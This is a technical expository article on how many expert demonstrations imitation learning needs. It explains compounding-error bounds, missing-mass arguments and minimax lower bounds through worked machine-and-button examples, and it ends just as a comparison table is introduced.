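# How many demonstrations imitation learning needs: guarantees in terms of sample size and horizon

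## The learning problem and how its guarantees are stated

Imitation learning is machine learning that trains a system to make a sequence of decisions by copying an expert. The training data record the situation the expert faced at each moment and the action the expert then took. Engineers use it where a task is easier to demonstrate than to score, as in driving or robotic grasping. The simplest method, behavior cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the situation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that training a language model to predict the next piece of existing text has the same mathematical form.

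The data consist of N recorded episodes, each H steps long. Longer episodes supply more data, but they also give the learner more chances to make mistakes and usually more reward to lose. Theorists therefore state their guarantees in terms of both N and H.

### The decision process

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon H, a starting distribution over states, transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and a reward for each step.

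One of the proofs by Foster and colleagues uses a small environment that can be pictured as an operator minding a machine for a shift of H minutes. The machine starts in normal mode with probability 1 − Δ and in fault mode with probability Δ, and it stays in that mode whatever the operator does. Every minute the operator presses a green or a red button. Neither button earns anything in normal mode, but in fault mode one of them earns one unit of reward per minute and the other earns nothing. The expert knows which button earns the reward in fault mode, and always presses green in normal mode.

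The two modes are the states and the two buttons are the actions. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state; it may choose at random, and it may change from step to step. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H. The value of the policy is its expected total reward:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H].

Two further functions give the part of this total that remains from a given step. Vₕ(s) is the expected reward from step h to the end when a policy is in state s at step h. Qₕ(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and the policy chooses every action after that. For the expert in fault mode at minute h, V is H − h + 1, because each remaining minute gives a reward of 1. Q for the wrong button is H − h, so a single wrong press loses a reward of 1 when the expert handles the rest of the shift.

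The recoverability μ is the largest such loss over all states, actions and steps, so here μ = 1. If a wrong press instead tripped a breaker and ended all pay for the shift, a mistake in the first minute would lose H units of pay, and μ would equal H. Environments like this are why the shortfall grows with H² in the classical bound.

### What the learner has to match

The performance gap is J(expert) − J(learner). A learner that presses the wrong button throughout every faulty shift loses H units in each one. A fraction Δ of shifts are faulty, so its gap is ΔH.

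This definition does not require the expert to be good. Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, and the gap is negative if the learner does better. A small gap to a mediocre expert therefore guarantees only mediocre performance.

The learner never sees rewards, either in the recordings or afterwards. People often turn to demonstrations because they cannot write down a satisfactory reward function. Since the learner does not know the reward function, a guarantee has to hold for every reward function in some permitted range. For example, two machines may start and move between states in exactly the same way, but one rewards green in fault mode and the other rewards red. The learner can tell them apart only by the expert's behavior in fault mode. Without rewards, it has no grounds for departing from the expert, even where doing so would earn more reward.

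### Three kinds of access

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, separate three settings by what the learner may use besides the expert's recorded behavior:

- **Offline.** The learner receives N trajectories, each an independent run of the expert's policy, and has no other contact with the expert or the environment.
- **Interactive.** The learner acts in the environment for N episodes and can ask, in each state it reaches, what the expert would do there. This is at least as much power as offline access, since a learner that simply obeys every answer ends up with N expert trajectories.
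- **Known dynamics.** The learner has the N offline trajectories and also knows the starting distribution and all transition probabilities. An accurate robot simulator comes close to this.

In the machine example, the extra access helps very little. Knowing the dynamics does not reveal which button gives the reward. Asking the expert helps only on a shift that starts in fault mode, and the learner cannot make a shift start that way.

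Sample sizes from different settings are not automatically comparable. One interactive episode requires H answers from the expert, who may find answering questions about somebody else's driving more tedious than driving. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count individual states, where an offline state-action pair counts as 1 and an interactive answer counts as C, with C at least 1. No method beats behavior cloning in general when samples are counted in trajectories, but they prove that interaction can do better when samples are counted in states, provided mistakes are easy to recover from and C is not too large.

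When the learner can also interact with the environment or query the expert, a guarantee may count those interactions or queries as well as demonstrations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives separate lower bounds for expert demonstrations and for the learner's interactions with the environment. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), the learner queries the expert along its own trajectories and uses the answers to find a useful value function, so its model does not have to be able to represent the expert's policy.

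### Why the sample size is N and not N times H

The usual supervised learning guarantees assume independent examples. Separate trajectories are independent of each other, but the steps within one trajectory generally are not, so these guarantees do not generally apply if all N × H state-action pairs in N trajectories are treated as individual data points.

Suppose there are 100 recorded shifts of 480 minutes, or 48,000 button presses, and Δ is 1 in 1,000. The chance that none of the shifts began in fault mode is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Shifts ten times as long would yield 480,000 presses but leave that chance unchanged, because every press after the first in a shift gives the same information as the first. The same dependence explains Foster and colleagues' general finding that the error of the fitted policy on the expert's states need not shrink as H grows, even when the learner has only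 two candidate policies to choose between.

That is a worst case, and some problems are easier. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of measuring the effective sample size. Treating each trajectory as one data point gives an effective size of N with hardly any assumptions. If the process becomes nearly independent of its past after about κ steps (its mixing time), the effective size is N × H / κ. The machine's behavior always depends on its starting mode, so this second measure doesn't help there. The paper's own analysis recovers the full N × H for estimating a model's parameters, provided that longer trajectories keep adding information about all of them.

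*Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) shows that in linear regression with d-dimensional inputs, the worst-case prediction error is of order d/(NH) once N exceeds a constant multiple of d, a rate that independent examples would not improve. With fewer trajectories, the worst-case error is at least of order d²/(N²H), which is larger by a factor of d/N.

These results concern parameters and predictions rather than the performance gap, but imitation learning has a similar exception. If every step were an independent copy of the same one-step problem, and the same rule applied to all of them, longer episodes would help. So the safe sample size for an arbitrary environment is N, and using N × H requires an assumption about how the steps relate.

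### Reward range, and two meanings of "linear in H"

The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, the reward range. Under dense rewards, each step can give a reward of up to 1, so R can be as large as H, as with the machine that pays by the minute. Under sparse rewards, R stays constant as H grows. For example, if the only reward is a bonus of 1 for finishing a shift without a wrong press, R is 1 however long the shift is.

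Without a convention for R, a comparison across horizons mixes the difficulty of the problem with the scale of the rewards. In *Open Problem*, Jiang and Agarwal (2018) asked whether long horizons make learning more than superficially harder in reinforcement learning, where the learner does see rewards. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, set out two ways to normalize rewards. One caps the reward at each step at 1/H. The other caps only the total, at 1, and so also covers tasks where a single step carries the whole reward. Under the second, weaker cap, they proved that with finitely many states and actions, the number of episodes needed grows at most logarithmically with H.

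The same ambiguity affects the phrase "linear in H". Suppose rewards are dense and a theorem bounds the gap by 10H/N. To keep the gap below a fixed ε units of reward, the learner needs N = 10H/ε trajectories, which is linear in H. To keep it below a fixed share α of the maximum H, it needs 10H/N ≤ αH, or N = 10/α, and the horizon has dropped out. For a bound of 10H²/N the two answers are 10H²/ε and 10H/α. With ε = 5 units and α = 5%, the number of trajectories comes to:

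| Bound on the gap | Target | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10H/N | 5 units | 200 | 2,000 |
| 10H/N | 5% of H | 200 | 200 |
| 10H²/N | 5 units | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 10H²/N | 5% of H | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Papers on imitation learning mostly use the absolute convention, so "quadratic" usually means that H² trajectories are needed for a gap of constant size. Which convention suits a task depends on what a unit of reward represents. Wang and colleagues relay an argument by Jiang and Agarwal that, in many long control tasks, a normalized error below 1/H is not an interesting target. Under dense rewards, such an error would mean losing less than one unit in an entire episode. Normalized error is surely the better measure when each lost unit is a moment of slightly slow walking, but absolute error matters when each is a collision.

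### Reading upper and lower bounds

Setting an upper bound on the gap equal to ε and solving for N gives a sufficient number of demonstrations. If the gap is at most B/N, B/ε trajectories suffice for a gap of ε. If it is at most B/√N, B²/ε² suffice. With B = 100 and ε = 1, these formulas give 100 and 10,000 trajectories, and halving ε doubles the first number but quadruples the second. The symbols O and ≲ hide constants, and Õ also hides logarithms, so formulas derived from such bounds are better guides to how the number of demonstrations scales than to the number itself. A bound larger than R is uninformative because no learner can lose more than R.

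Many proofs use a measure of how far the learner's behavior is from the expert's. The 0-1 loss is the share of steps on which the learner's action differs from the expert's, usually averaged over states the expert visits. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When the distributions are over whole trajectories, this distance directly bounds the reward gap, so a distance of 0.02 means a gap of at most 0.02R. The 0-1 loss does not directly bound the gap in this way, because the learner may reach states that the expert never visits.

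A minimax lower bound runs in the other direction: for every algorithm, there is some environment and expert on which the gap is at least a given size. The machine yields one in a few lines. Take the version where green pays in fault mode and the version where red pays. With probability (1 − Δ)ᴺ no recorded shift starts in fault mode, and the data from the two versions are then identical. Whatever the learner goes on to press in fault mode is wrong in one version or the other, so its two gaps add up to ΔH. On at least one version, therefore, the expected gap is no smaller than

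(1 − Δ)ᴺ × ΔH/2.

Setting Δ = 1/N makes this at least H/(8N) for any N ≥ 2. Foster and colleagues prove the same H/N rate with a smaller constant, and their bound covers learners that query the expert or know the dynamics.

The bad environment is chosen after the algorithm and changes with N, since faults become rarer as the data grow. On one fixed machine, with Δ held constant, the expression above falls exponentially in N. A minimax lower bound thus limits what anyone can prove without further assumptions, but it poorly predicts the learning curve on a particular task. When an upper bound matches the lower bound up to constants, the shared rate is the minimax rate.

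Some lower bounds in this literature are weaker because they apply to only one type of learner. In Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example, a learner that errs with probability ε loses on the order of H²ε. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that behavior cloning has a gap of zero on the same example after a single trajectory. The example therefore shows that a given error rate can lead to a large loss, but not that learners must have that error rate after N demonstrations.

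Finally, the gap is random, because it depends on which trajectories the expert produced. A guarantee in expectation bounds the average gap over datasets, while a high-probability guarantee bounds the gap for all but a fraction δ of them. The average may not be close to the gap for any one dataset. For example, with N = 100 and Δ = 1/100, about 37% of datasets contain no faulty shift, so the learner has to guess what the expert would do in one, while the other 63% let it copy the expert perfectly.

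For behavior cloning with a deterministic expert and S states, Rajaraman and colleagues bound the gap both in expectation and with high probability. The expected gap is at most of order SH²/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most of that order plus a term of order √S · H² log(H/δ)/N. Because δ appears only inside the logarithm, requiring more confidence increases this bound slowly. Markov's inequality can also convert the bound in expectation into a high-probability bound, but it multiplies the bound by 1/δ (1,000 for 99.9% confidence) and applies only if the gap cannot be negative.

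The expected gap can shrink faster than any bound that holds with high probability. This can happen when the learner sometimes beats the expert by luck, because the resulting negative gaps partly cancel the positive ones in the average. Foster and colleagues describe such a case for experts that randomize their actions in small, finite environments. A rate of 1/N is achievable in expectation, yet for every algorithm there is a problem on which the gap is of order 1/√N or worse with probability at least 1/8.

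## How per-step mistakes add up over an episode

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model will face the same kind of data it trained on. Behavior cloning breaks this assumption because the learner's actions help determine which states it sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that mistakes can compound as a result, and bounded the performance gap between the learner and the expert by a quantity that grows with the square of the horizon.

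Their result is a reduction, meaning that it turns a guarantee about predicting the expert's action into a guarantee about earning reward. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the learner's action differs from the expert's with average probability ε over the states the expert visits. Then the gap is at most εH², where ε is now an error rate rather than a target for the gap.

### A learner that never recovers

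In the version of the machine where a wrong press trips a breaker and ends all pay for the shift, the expert earns 1 unit per minute, or H in total. The learner presses the wrong button with probability ε in each minute the machine runs.

For the first mistake to come in minute t, the learner must press correctly t − 1 times and then err, which has probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. It then loses the pay for minute t and for every later minute, H − t + 1 units in all. Multiplying the two and adding over t, as Rajaraman and colleagues do in their informal version of the argument, gives the expected loss:

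Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᴴ⁻¹.

When εH is small, the powers of 1 − ε are all close to 1, and the sum is close to ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2. The sum grows with H² because there are H chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake spoils about half the episode on average.

For ε = 0.001, the table compares this learner with one whose mistakes cost one unit each and have no further effect:

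| H | Each mistake costs 1 unit | Learner never recovers | Bound εH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

Increasing the episode length from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. The growth can't stay quadratic because the loss can't exceed H, and at 10,000 steps the learner loses about 90% of that maximum. The bound εH² reaches H when H = 1/ε, here 1,000 steps, and is uninformative for episodes of that length or longer.

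### The general bound

The theorem allows the learner's mistakes to depend on one another and their rate to vary from step to step, as happens with real learners. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in a state that the expert reaches at step t. The error rate ε is the average of ε₁, …, ε_H. Assume for now that the expert is deterministic.

Imagine running the two policies side by side with the same luck, so that they start in the same state and move to the same next state whenever they choose the same action. Until they first disagree, the learner is in a state on the expert's own path. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. The proof assumes nothing about what the learner does afterwards and simply writes off the remaining H − t + 1 units:

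gap ≤ Hε₁ + (H − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_H ≤ H(ε₁ + … + ε_H) = εH².

The last inequality treats every mistake as if it came at the first step. If the error rate is the same at every step, the middle expression is εH(H + 1)/2, about half the final bound. The full εH² is needed only for learners that make their mistakes early.

Ross and Bagnell's tightness example is a learner of this kind. *Behavioral Cloning*, a set of lecture slides (Sokolov, 2018), presents it with three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and two actions. Every episode starts in s₀, where the expert chooses action 1 and moves to s₁, where it chooses action 2 for the rest of the episode. The expert would choose action 1 in s₂ but never reaches it. The learner chooses action 1 in s₀ with probability 1 − εH, and action 2 in both other states.

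On the expert's states, this learner makes mistakes only at the first step, with probability εH, so its error rate averaged over the H steps is ε. If the first action is wrong, the learner loses all H units, so its expected loss is εH × H = εH². With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, it loses all 100 units in one episode in ten, or 10 units on average, about twice as much as the learner that spreads its mistakes evenly.

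### Whose states, and who acts next

Both learners do well on the expert's states but badly in their own episodes. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) attributes this to covariate shift (also commonly called distribution shift), meaning that the learner is trained on the expert's distribution over states but tested on its own.

An exact formula for the gap, the performance difference lemma, makes the shift visible. Theorists usually credit it to Kakade and Langford's 2002 paper *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a version of it with what amounts to a relay. Let the learner control the first t steps of an episode and the expert the rest. With t = 0 this is simply the expert, and with t = H it is the learner. Moving the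 handover one step later changes the value only through a single action, which the learner takes in a state it has reached by itself and after which the expert takes over. The H changes add up to the whole gap:

J(expert) − J(learner) = Σₜ E[Qₜ(s, expert's action) − Qₜ(s, learner's action)],

where s is the learner's state at step t and Q is the expert's Q function.

Each difference is zero where the two actions agree and at most μ, the recoverability, where they don't. If the learner errs at an average rate ε′ on the states it visits, the gap is therefore at most με′H. For fixed ε′ and μ, this bound is linear in H. However, the demonstrations contain only states the expert visited, so they don't directly show ε′.

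The relay can also start with the expert and finish with the learner. This gives a second exact formula, in which the states are the expert's and Q is the learner's. At step t the actions differ with probability εₜ, and a difference can change the learner's remaining reward by at most H − t + 1. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over t gives the classical bound. Unlike the error rate in the first formula, this one can be estimated with the help of the demonstrations. They don't show how badly the learner does after a mistake, so the bound uses the worst case.

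An example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite, shows that the quadratic loss can arise in forgiving environments as well as in unforgiving ones, such as the environment with the breaker. The task is to label a sequence, and each wrong label adds one to the loss. During training the classifier receives the correct previous label as input, but in use it receives its own previous output.

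Sokolov works through a case in which all the correct labels in a sequence are the same and the classifier repeats the label before it with probability 1 − ε. During training this is nearly always right. In use, one slip makes the following labels wrong as well, until a second slip happens to put things right. The expected number of wrong labels is

H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴴ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2,

which is close to εH(H + 1)/2 for small ε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100 it comes to 4.7, so an error rate of 0.1% in training has become 4.7% in use. Yet an expert who took over after any slip would label everything correctly from then on, so μ is only 1. The damage comes entirely from the learner's behavior in situations that the training data never contained. DAgger, the interactive method that Ross and colleagues propose, has the expert label the states the learner itself reaches, so that training can reduce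 ε′ directly.

### Experts that randomize

If the expert chooses at random, there is no single expert action for the learner to match, so Rajaraman and colleagues replace the error rate with the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over the expert's states and over all steps. If the expert presses green 60% of the time in some state and the learner presses it 50% of the time, the distance in that state is 0.1. If ε is the average distance, the gap is again at most εH², and never more than H.

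Nothing else has to change because, by the second relay formula, moving 0.1 of the probability from one action to another at step t can lower the expected return by at most 0.1 × (H − t + 1). When the expert and learner are both deterministic, the distance is 1 where they disagree and 0 where they agree, so the result reduces to the original theorem.

Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, had already allowed for random experts, in work concurrent with Ross and Bagnell's. They consider a deterministic learner that fails to match the expert's sampled action with probability at most ε at every step. With rewards of at most 1 per step, they prove two bounds:

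- For any expert, the gap is at most 2√ε · H².
- For an expert whose value is within Δ of the best possible, the gap is at most 4εH³ + Δ.

The square root comes from splitting the expert's states into two groups. In the first, the expert chooses the learner's action with probability at least 1 − ε₁, for some threshold ε₁. These states contribute at most ε₁H² to the loss. The other states make up at most a fraction ε/ε₁ of the expert's visits and contribute at most (ε/ε₁)H². Setting ε₁ = √ε makes both bounds equal to √ε H².

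Syed and Schapire conclude that good experts are easier to imitate. To halve the first bound, ε must fall by a factor of four, whereas halving ε is enough to halve the first term of the second bound. At H = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the first bound is 20 and the second is 4 + Δ.

That conclusion depends on the square root, which is avoidable. When the learner is deterministic, its total variation distance from the expert in a given state equals the probability that the expert chooses a different action from the learner's. The average distance is therefore at most Syed and Schapire's ε, and the total variation bound gives εH² for every expert, good or bad. In the numerical example, this bound is 0.01, far below both 20 and 4.

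The same bound also follows from a union bound over the steps of an episode. The expert departs from the learner's choices somewhere in an episode with probability at most εH. Every trajectory without such a departure is at least as likely under the learner as under the expert, and any other trajectory has a return of at most H, so the learner's expected return is at most εH² below the expert's.

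The paper gives a better reason to think that a learner can differ from a good expert without doing much worse. Suppose an optimal expert chooses at random, with equal probability, between two equally good actions in every state. A deterministic learner can match the expert's action at most half the time, so ε is at least 1/2 and all of these bounds are useless. But the learner performs as well as the expert if it always picks one of the two good actions.

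### Discounted rewards

For tasks with no fixed last step, the usual model weights a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, show how an error spreads in this setting. Let ε be the average total variation distance between the policies' actions on the expert's states, weighting early states more heavily in the same way as rewards. Their argument has three steps:

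1. The distributions over states differ by at most εγ/(1 − γ), because a different action now can change all later states.
2. The distributions over state-action pairs differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), which adds the difference in the actions themselves.
3. The values differ by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the result of step 2, where every reward lies between −R_max and R_max.

Together these bound the gap by 2R_max · ε/(1 − γ)². *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019), an earlier paper by the same authors, states the theorem in this form. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the first two steps give 0.099 and 0.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor of 2 is unnecessary and the gap is at most 10, the same as εH² at H = 100.

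One factor of the effective horizon comes from the drift in the states and the other from adding up rewards. Xu and colleagues give an example with three states, two of which the process can never leave, to show that the dependence on the square of the effective horizon is unavoidable in the worst case.

### What the reduction leaves out

The bound εH² takes the error rate ε as given, so showing how ε shrinks with the number of demonstrations N requires a separate argument. For a deterministic expert in a finite policy class Π, the corollary by Xu and colleagues in effect replaces ε with log(|Π|/δ)/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. The corollary assumes that the m recorded state-action pairs are independent. Pairs from the same demonstration may not be, so in an arbitrary environment the safe value for m is N.

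Using total variation distance in this second step makes random experts look much harder to imitate than they are. Rajaraman and colleagues note that even with a single state and A possible actions, the distance shrinks no faster than about √(A/N), while the error rate for a deterministic expert shrinks like 1/N. A different proof avoids most of the penalty from this slower rate. For continuous actions such as steering angles, exact agreement is hardly a usable measure, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that small deviations can grow exponentially over an episode.

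The reduction guarantees a small gap when the error rate is small, but a large error rate does not always cause a large gap. On the original machine, a learner could copy the expert in fault mode but press red instead of green in normal mode, where neither button gives a reward. It would disagree with the expert on almost every step, but its gap would be zero.

One demonstration is enough in the three-state example, so the example does not establish a lower bound on the number of demonstrations either. A single expert trajectory contains action 1 in s₀ and action 2 in s₁. Behavior cloning copies both, never enters s₂, and matches the expert exactly for any H. A lower bound in N needs environments where the expert visits states that N trajectories are likely to miss, and where a wrong guess in one of those states hurts performance for the rest of the episode.

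## Finite state spaces: the quadratic rate and why it cannot be beaten

In a problem with finitely many states, behavior cloning can copy a deterministic expert exactly wherever a demonstration shows the expert's action, so it can err only in states that the demonstrations missed. Rajaraman and colleagues used this to prove their SH²/N bound on the expected gap, the first end-to-end account of how the gap depends on N. They also constructed environments in which no method achieves a better rate, even if it can query the expert.

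### The probability of meeting an unseen state

The expert may follow a different rule at each step, so the learner keeps a separate record for each step. If some demonstration was in state s at step t, the learner repeats the action the expert took there. One observation is enough, because a deterministic expert would take the same action again. Everywhere else, the learner may take any action. All such policies fit the data equally well, since the demonstrations do not depend on what the expert would have done in states it never reached. The upper bound holds for all of them.

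The learner's error rate at step t is therefore at most the probability that the expert's state at step t is one that no demonstration visited at that step. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. It matters wherever people sample from a large set, such as the fish in a pond or the words in a body of text (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011, *The Missing Mass Problem*). After a day's fishing, the missing mass is the chance that the next fish belongs to a species not yet caught.

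Suppose the expert is in a given state at step t with probability p. All N demonstrations miss that state with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the state adds p(1 − p)ᴺ to the missing mass on average. With N = 1,000, a state of probability 1% adds only 0.0000004, because the demonstrations almost certainly include it. A state of probability one in a million adds 0.000001. The demonstrations almost certainly miss it, but the learner will almost certainly not visit it either. The states that add the most have a probability of about one in a thousand, and each adds about 0.00037.

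For any N, p(1 − p)ᴺ is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), where it is below 1/(eN). *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (2023) derives this by differentiation. Rajaraman and colleagues use the slightly looser bound 4/(9N). Summing over the S states shows that the expected missing mass at any step is at most S/(eN), whatever the distribution over states.

The reduction from the previous section turns this error rate into a bound of SH²/(eN) on the expected gap, or about half that, because the same bound on the error rate holds at every step:

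expected gap ≤ S/(eN) × H(H + 1)/2.

With 22 states, 1,000 demonstrations and 50 steps, the expected error rate is at most 0.0081 and the expected gap is at most 10.3 units out of 50.

This bound does not depend on the number of actions. Rajaraman and colleagues believed it was the first such guarantee to need no further assumptions. They compare it with a guarantee of order √(SAH⁵/N), where A is the number of actions, for FAIL, an earlier method that observes the expert's states but not its actions. With two actions and the numbers above, that expression is about 3,700, while SH²/N is 55. Both figures leave out constants. The comparison also favors behavior cloning, which sees the expert's actions and so does not have to work out which of the A actions produced the next state.

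### A guarantee for nearly every dataset

So far the bound is an average over datasets. To cover all but a fraction δ of them, Rajaraman and colleagues show that the missing mass rarely rises far above its average. At any one step, with probability at least 1 − δ/H, it is no more than

4S/(9N) + 3√S log(H/δ)/N.

Over H steps, the chance that this fails anywhere is at most H × δ/H = δ. Multiplying by H² then gives a bound on the gap:

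gap ≤ (H²/N) × (4S/9 + 3√S log(H/δ)).

The second term is there because the bound must hold with probability 1 − δ. It grows more slowly with S than the first term, but it is larger in small problems. For H = 50 and δ = 5%, it stays larger until S reaches about 2,200. With 22 states, the two terms in the brackets are 9.8 and 97, and the bound takes more than 5,300 demonstrations to drop below the trivial value of 50 units.

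Much of this pessimism comes from the proof. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) proves another bound on the missing mass, whose confidence term is of order log(1/δ)/N, without the factor √S. Applying this bound at each step in the same way would make the confidence term in the imitation guarantee H² log(H/δ)/N, up to a constant. That constant is about 6,800, whereas Rajaraman and colleagues have 3√S, so the new term is smaller only for problems with more than about five million states.

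### Mimic-Emp and experts that randomize

If the expert acts at random, seeing one of its actions in a state is no longer enough to know how it behaves there. Rajaraman and colleagues analyze an extension of copying called Mimic-Emp, which plays each action at each step and state as often as the expert did in the demonstrations. If ten demonstrations reached a state at step 12 and the expert pressed green in seven of them, Mimic-Emp presses green there with probability 0.7. In states that the demonstrations missed at that step, it chooses uniformly at random. This policy makes the recorded actions as likely as possible, and for a deterministic expert it is ordinary copying.

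Mimic-Emp's expected gap can be zero even when the observed frequencies are far from the expert's true probabilities, so bounding the gap by that distance can give a poor estimate. Consider a one-step problem with a single state, where the expert chooses uniformly among 1,000 actions. After 100 demonstrations, Mimic-Emp plays at most 100 of those actions, so its total variation distance from the expert is at least 0.9. Its expected gap is still zero, because each recorded action is drawn from the expert's distribution, and playing a randomly chosen one earns, on average over datasets, exactly what the expert earns.

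Extending this to H steps takes more care because the learner's frequencies at different steps all come from the same demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues handle this dependence with a coupling, in which they build two random processes from the same random draws so that they can compare the two directly.

We can draw the expert's random choices in advance and store them in a table. For each state and step, the table has an infinite list of actions, each drawn independently from the expert's distribution there. The first demonstration to reach the state at that step uses the first entry, the second uses the next, and so on. Demonstrations produced this way have the same distribution as ordinary ones.

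Now compare two further policies. A "first-entry" learner plays the first entry of each list that the demonstrations used, and chooses uniformly at random elsewhere. An oracle plays the first entry of every list, including the lists that no demonstration touched. No real learner could do this, but the oracle is useful as a link in the proof:

1. Mimic-Emp and the first-entry learner have the same expected value. An episode passes through each step once, so it needs only one action from any list, and a randomly chosen recorded entry has the same distribution as the first.
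2. The oracle and the expert have the same expected value, because every entry that the oracle plays is a draw from the expert's own distribution.
3. The first-entry learner and the oracle act identically until an episode reaches a state that the demonstrations missed at that step. Episodes that never do so contribute nothing to the difference, and any other episode contributes at most H.

The expected gap is therefore at most H times the probability that the oracle reaches a missed state. For a deterministic expert, the corresponding probability was a product, p(1 − p)ᴺ, because a new episode was independent of the demonstrations. The oracle's episode is not, since it uses the same first entries as they do. The proof falls back on a weaker fact: the probability that two things both happen is at most the smaller of their separate probabilities, here p and (1 − p)ᴺ. For N of at least 3, the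 smaller one never exceeds log N/N. Adding over S states and H steps and multiplying by H gives

expected gap ≤ SH² log N/N.

This bound also does not depend on the number of actions. It has an extra factor of log N compared with the bound for deterministic experts, which is 6.9 for 1,000 demonstrations. With 22 states and 50 steps, the bound becomes informative at just over 10,000 demonstrations. It holds only on average over datasets, because the first two steps of the argument let gains from lucky datasets cancel losses from unlucky ones.

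Both upper bounds also assume that the expert's action depends only on the current state and step, so there are SH situations to learn, or 1,100 in the example. If the expert uses the whole history, the number of situations can grow exponentially with the horizon. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) adapts the lower-bound technique of Rajaraman and colleagues to such experts. It gives a problem where (S − 1)ᴴ⁻¹ − 1 demonstrations are too few to reproduce the expert's distribution over trajectories, even for a learner that knows the dynamics. That is 1,023 demonstrations for 3 states and 11 steps, and more than 10⁶⁴ for 22 states and 50 steps.

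Reproducing whole trajectories is harder than matching expected reward, though. The expected total reward depends only on how often each action occurs in each state at each step, and a memoryless policy can always reproduce those frequencies. The exponential count therefore applies when the learner must also match, say, how much the expert's returns vary, and it does not by itself imply a large performance gap.

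### An environment that is hard for every learner

The calculation of the missing mass shows that states with a probability of about 1/(N + 1) make a problem hardest for every learner.

Rajaraman and colleagues combine such states with the harshest possible penalty for a mistake. Their construction works for any S ≥ 3 and A ≥ 2, and is like a more elaborate version of the machine with the breaker. Each minute, a panel shows one of S − 1 codes. One code is routine and the other S − 2 are rare, each appearing with probability 1/(N + 1). For each code and minute, exactly one button is correct. Pressing it gives one unit of reward, and the machine then draws the next code from the same distribution. Any other button gives no reward and trips the breaker. The tripped machine is the last of the S states, and it is absorbing, meaning that no action leads out of it. It never gives any reward.

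The expert always knows the correct button and earns H units. Suppose that the correct button is drawn independently and uniformly at random for every code at every minute. The demonstrations reveal the correct button only for the pairs of code and minute that they contain, so whatever the learner presses for any other pair is correct with probability 1/A.

Take S = 22, N = 1,000, H = 50 and A = 2. There are 20 rare codes, each with probability 1/1,001, and the routine code appears about 98% of the time. The calculation then runs as follows:

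- At a given minute, all 1,000 demonstrations miss a given rare code with probability (1,000/1,001)¹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368. Of the 20 × 50 = 1,000 pairs of rare code and minute, they miss about 368.
- In a new episode, the code at a given minute is one that they missed at that minute with probability 20 × 0.368/1,001 ≈ 0.00735.
- The learner then guesses, and is wrong half the time. Its chance of tripping the breaker in any minute is therefore q ≈ 0.00368, provided the machine is still running.
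- The learner earns the unit for minute t only if it has made no mistake up to and including that minute, which has probability (1 − q)ᵗ. These probabilities add up to 45.6 over the 50 minutes.

The expected gap is 50 − 45.6 = 4.4 units. About 17% of episodes end with a tripped breaker, and those episodes lose about 26 units on average.

Every learner has an expected gap of at least 4.4 when averaged over the random choices of the correct buttons. So for any given learner, at least one set of choices gives an expected gap of 4.4 or more. This turns an average over experts into a worst case, which is why the theorem can be stated for a deterministic expert even though the proof picks one at random.

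The number of missed pairs varies by only about 15 either way, so nearly every set of 1,000 demonstrations leaves a copying learner with a gap fairly close to the average of 4.4. In the earlier machine with a single rare fault mode, the learner could learn everything from some datasets but had to guess with others.

To get a formula for all S, N and H, Rajaraman and colleagues count only episodes in which the learner meets a missed code in the first half. This happens with probability of order SH/N when that quantity is below 1. The learner's guess is then wrong with probability 1 − 1/A, and a wrong guess loses it about half the episode or more. Multiplying the two probabilities by this loss gives a gap of order SH²/N, capped at H. With the numbers above, their inequality guarantees a gap of only 2.1 units, less than half the true figure, because they leave out the second half of the episode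 and round down elsewhere.

The next table compares the exact figures for this environment with the upper bound for behavior cloning. The probability of the rare codes is 1/(N + 1) in every row, so the environment changes with N.

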